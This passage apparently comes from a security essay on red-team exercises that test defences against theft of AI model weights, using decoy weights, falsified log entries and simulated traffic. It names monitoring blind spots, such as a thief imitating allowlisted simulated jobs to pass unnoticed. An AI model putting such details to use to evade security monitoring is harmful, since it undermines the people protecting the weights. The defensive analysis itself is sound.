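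### What a closer match costs

Making the decoy full size is the cheapest improvement. Storing two more terabytes costs little. The main drawback is the time required, since the testers need almost two weeks to move even the compressed copy at 10 gigabytes a day.

If the decoy has the same permissions and labels as the real weights, a server could fetch it by mistake and serve customers an old model or gibberish. The controllers could block the decoy in the software that deploys models, but they would have to hide the block from the defenders. The decoy also needs a believable history. RAND recommends approving and recording every full copy of the weights, so a copy with no record would look suspicious. The controllers would have to put a false entry in a security log, and at RAND's fourth security level nobody can edit those logs afterwards. They would need a separate, sealed record of which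 entries were false.

Simulating normal use takes more resources. Reading a two-terabyte decoy 200 times a day moves 400 terabytes across the internal network. If the software flags 5% of those reads too, the analysts get 20 false alerts a day instead of 10, which could make them worse at protecting the real weights during the exercise. Some genuine work, such as testing how quickly servers load a checkpoint, could replace the simulation.

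Simulated use can also weaken the monitoring. At the fourth level, RAND wants an alert for any communication that doesn't match a short list of understood behaviours. The simulated jobs would have to be on that list, and a thief who imitated them might pass unnoticed. The controllers should remove the simulated jobs from the list when the exercise ends.

The last remedy is to keep the defenders from knowing which copy is fake. RAND already advises that most employees should not know which honeypots are in use. If the exercise succeeds, analysts who believe that someone is stealing the flagship model may shut down the service or call the police. The controllers have to step in before that happens, but late enough to see how the analysts respond. They also need a live record of what the testers are doing, or they could mistake a real theft for part of the exercise and tell the analysts to ignore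 it.

A developer could avoid much of this by splitting the test in two. In the first part, the testers try to reach the real weights and prove they can read them by answering random checks, without moving the file. In the second, they start next to a full-size decoy in the same protected environment and try to get it out. The first part needs no simulated use, because the traffic around the real weights is genuine. RAND supports testing layers of defence separately and treats the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system's security.

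Splitting the test hides any connection between the two parts. An analyst who notices a strange read on Monday may watch the network more closely on Tuesday, so the defenders could do better against a continuous theft than the separate results suggest. The first part also gives the testers access to the real weights, so the developer has to trust them or supervise them closely.
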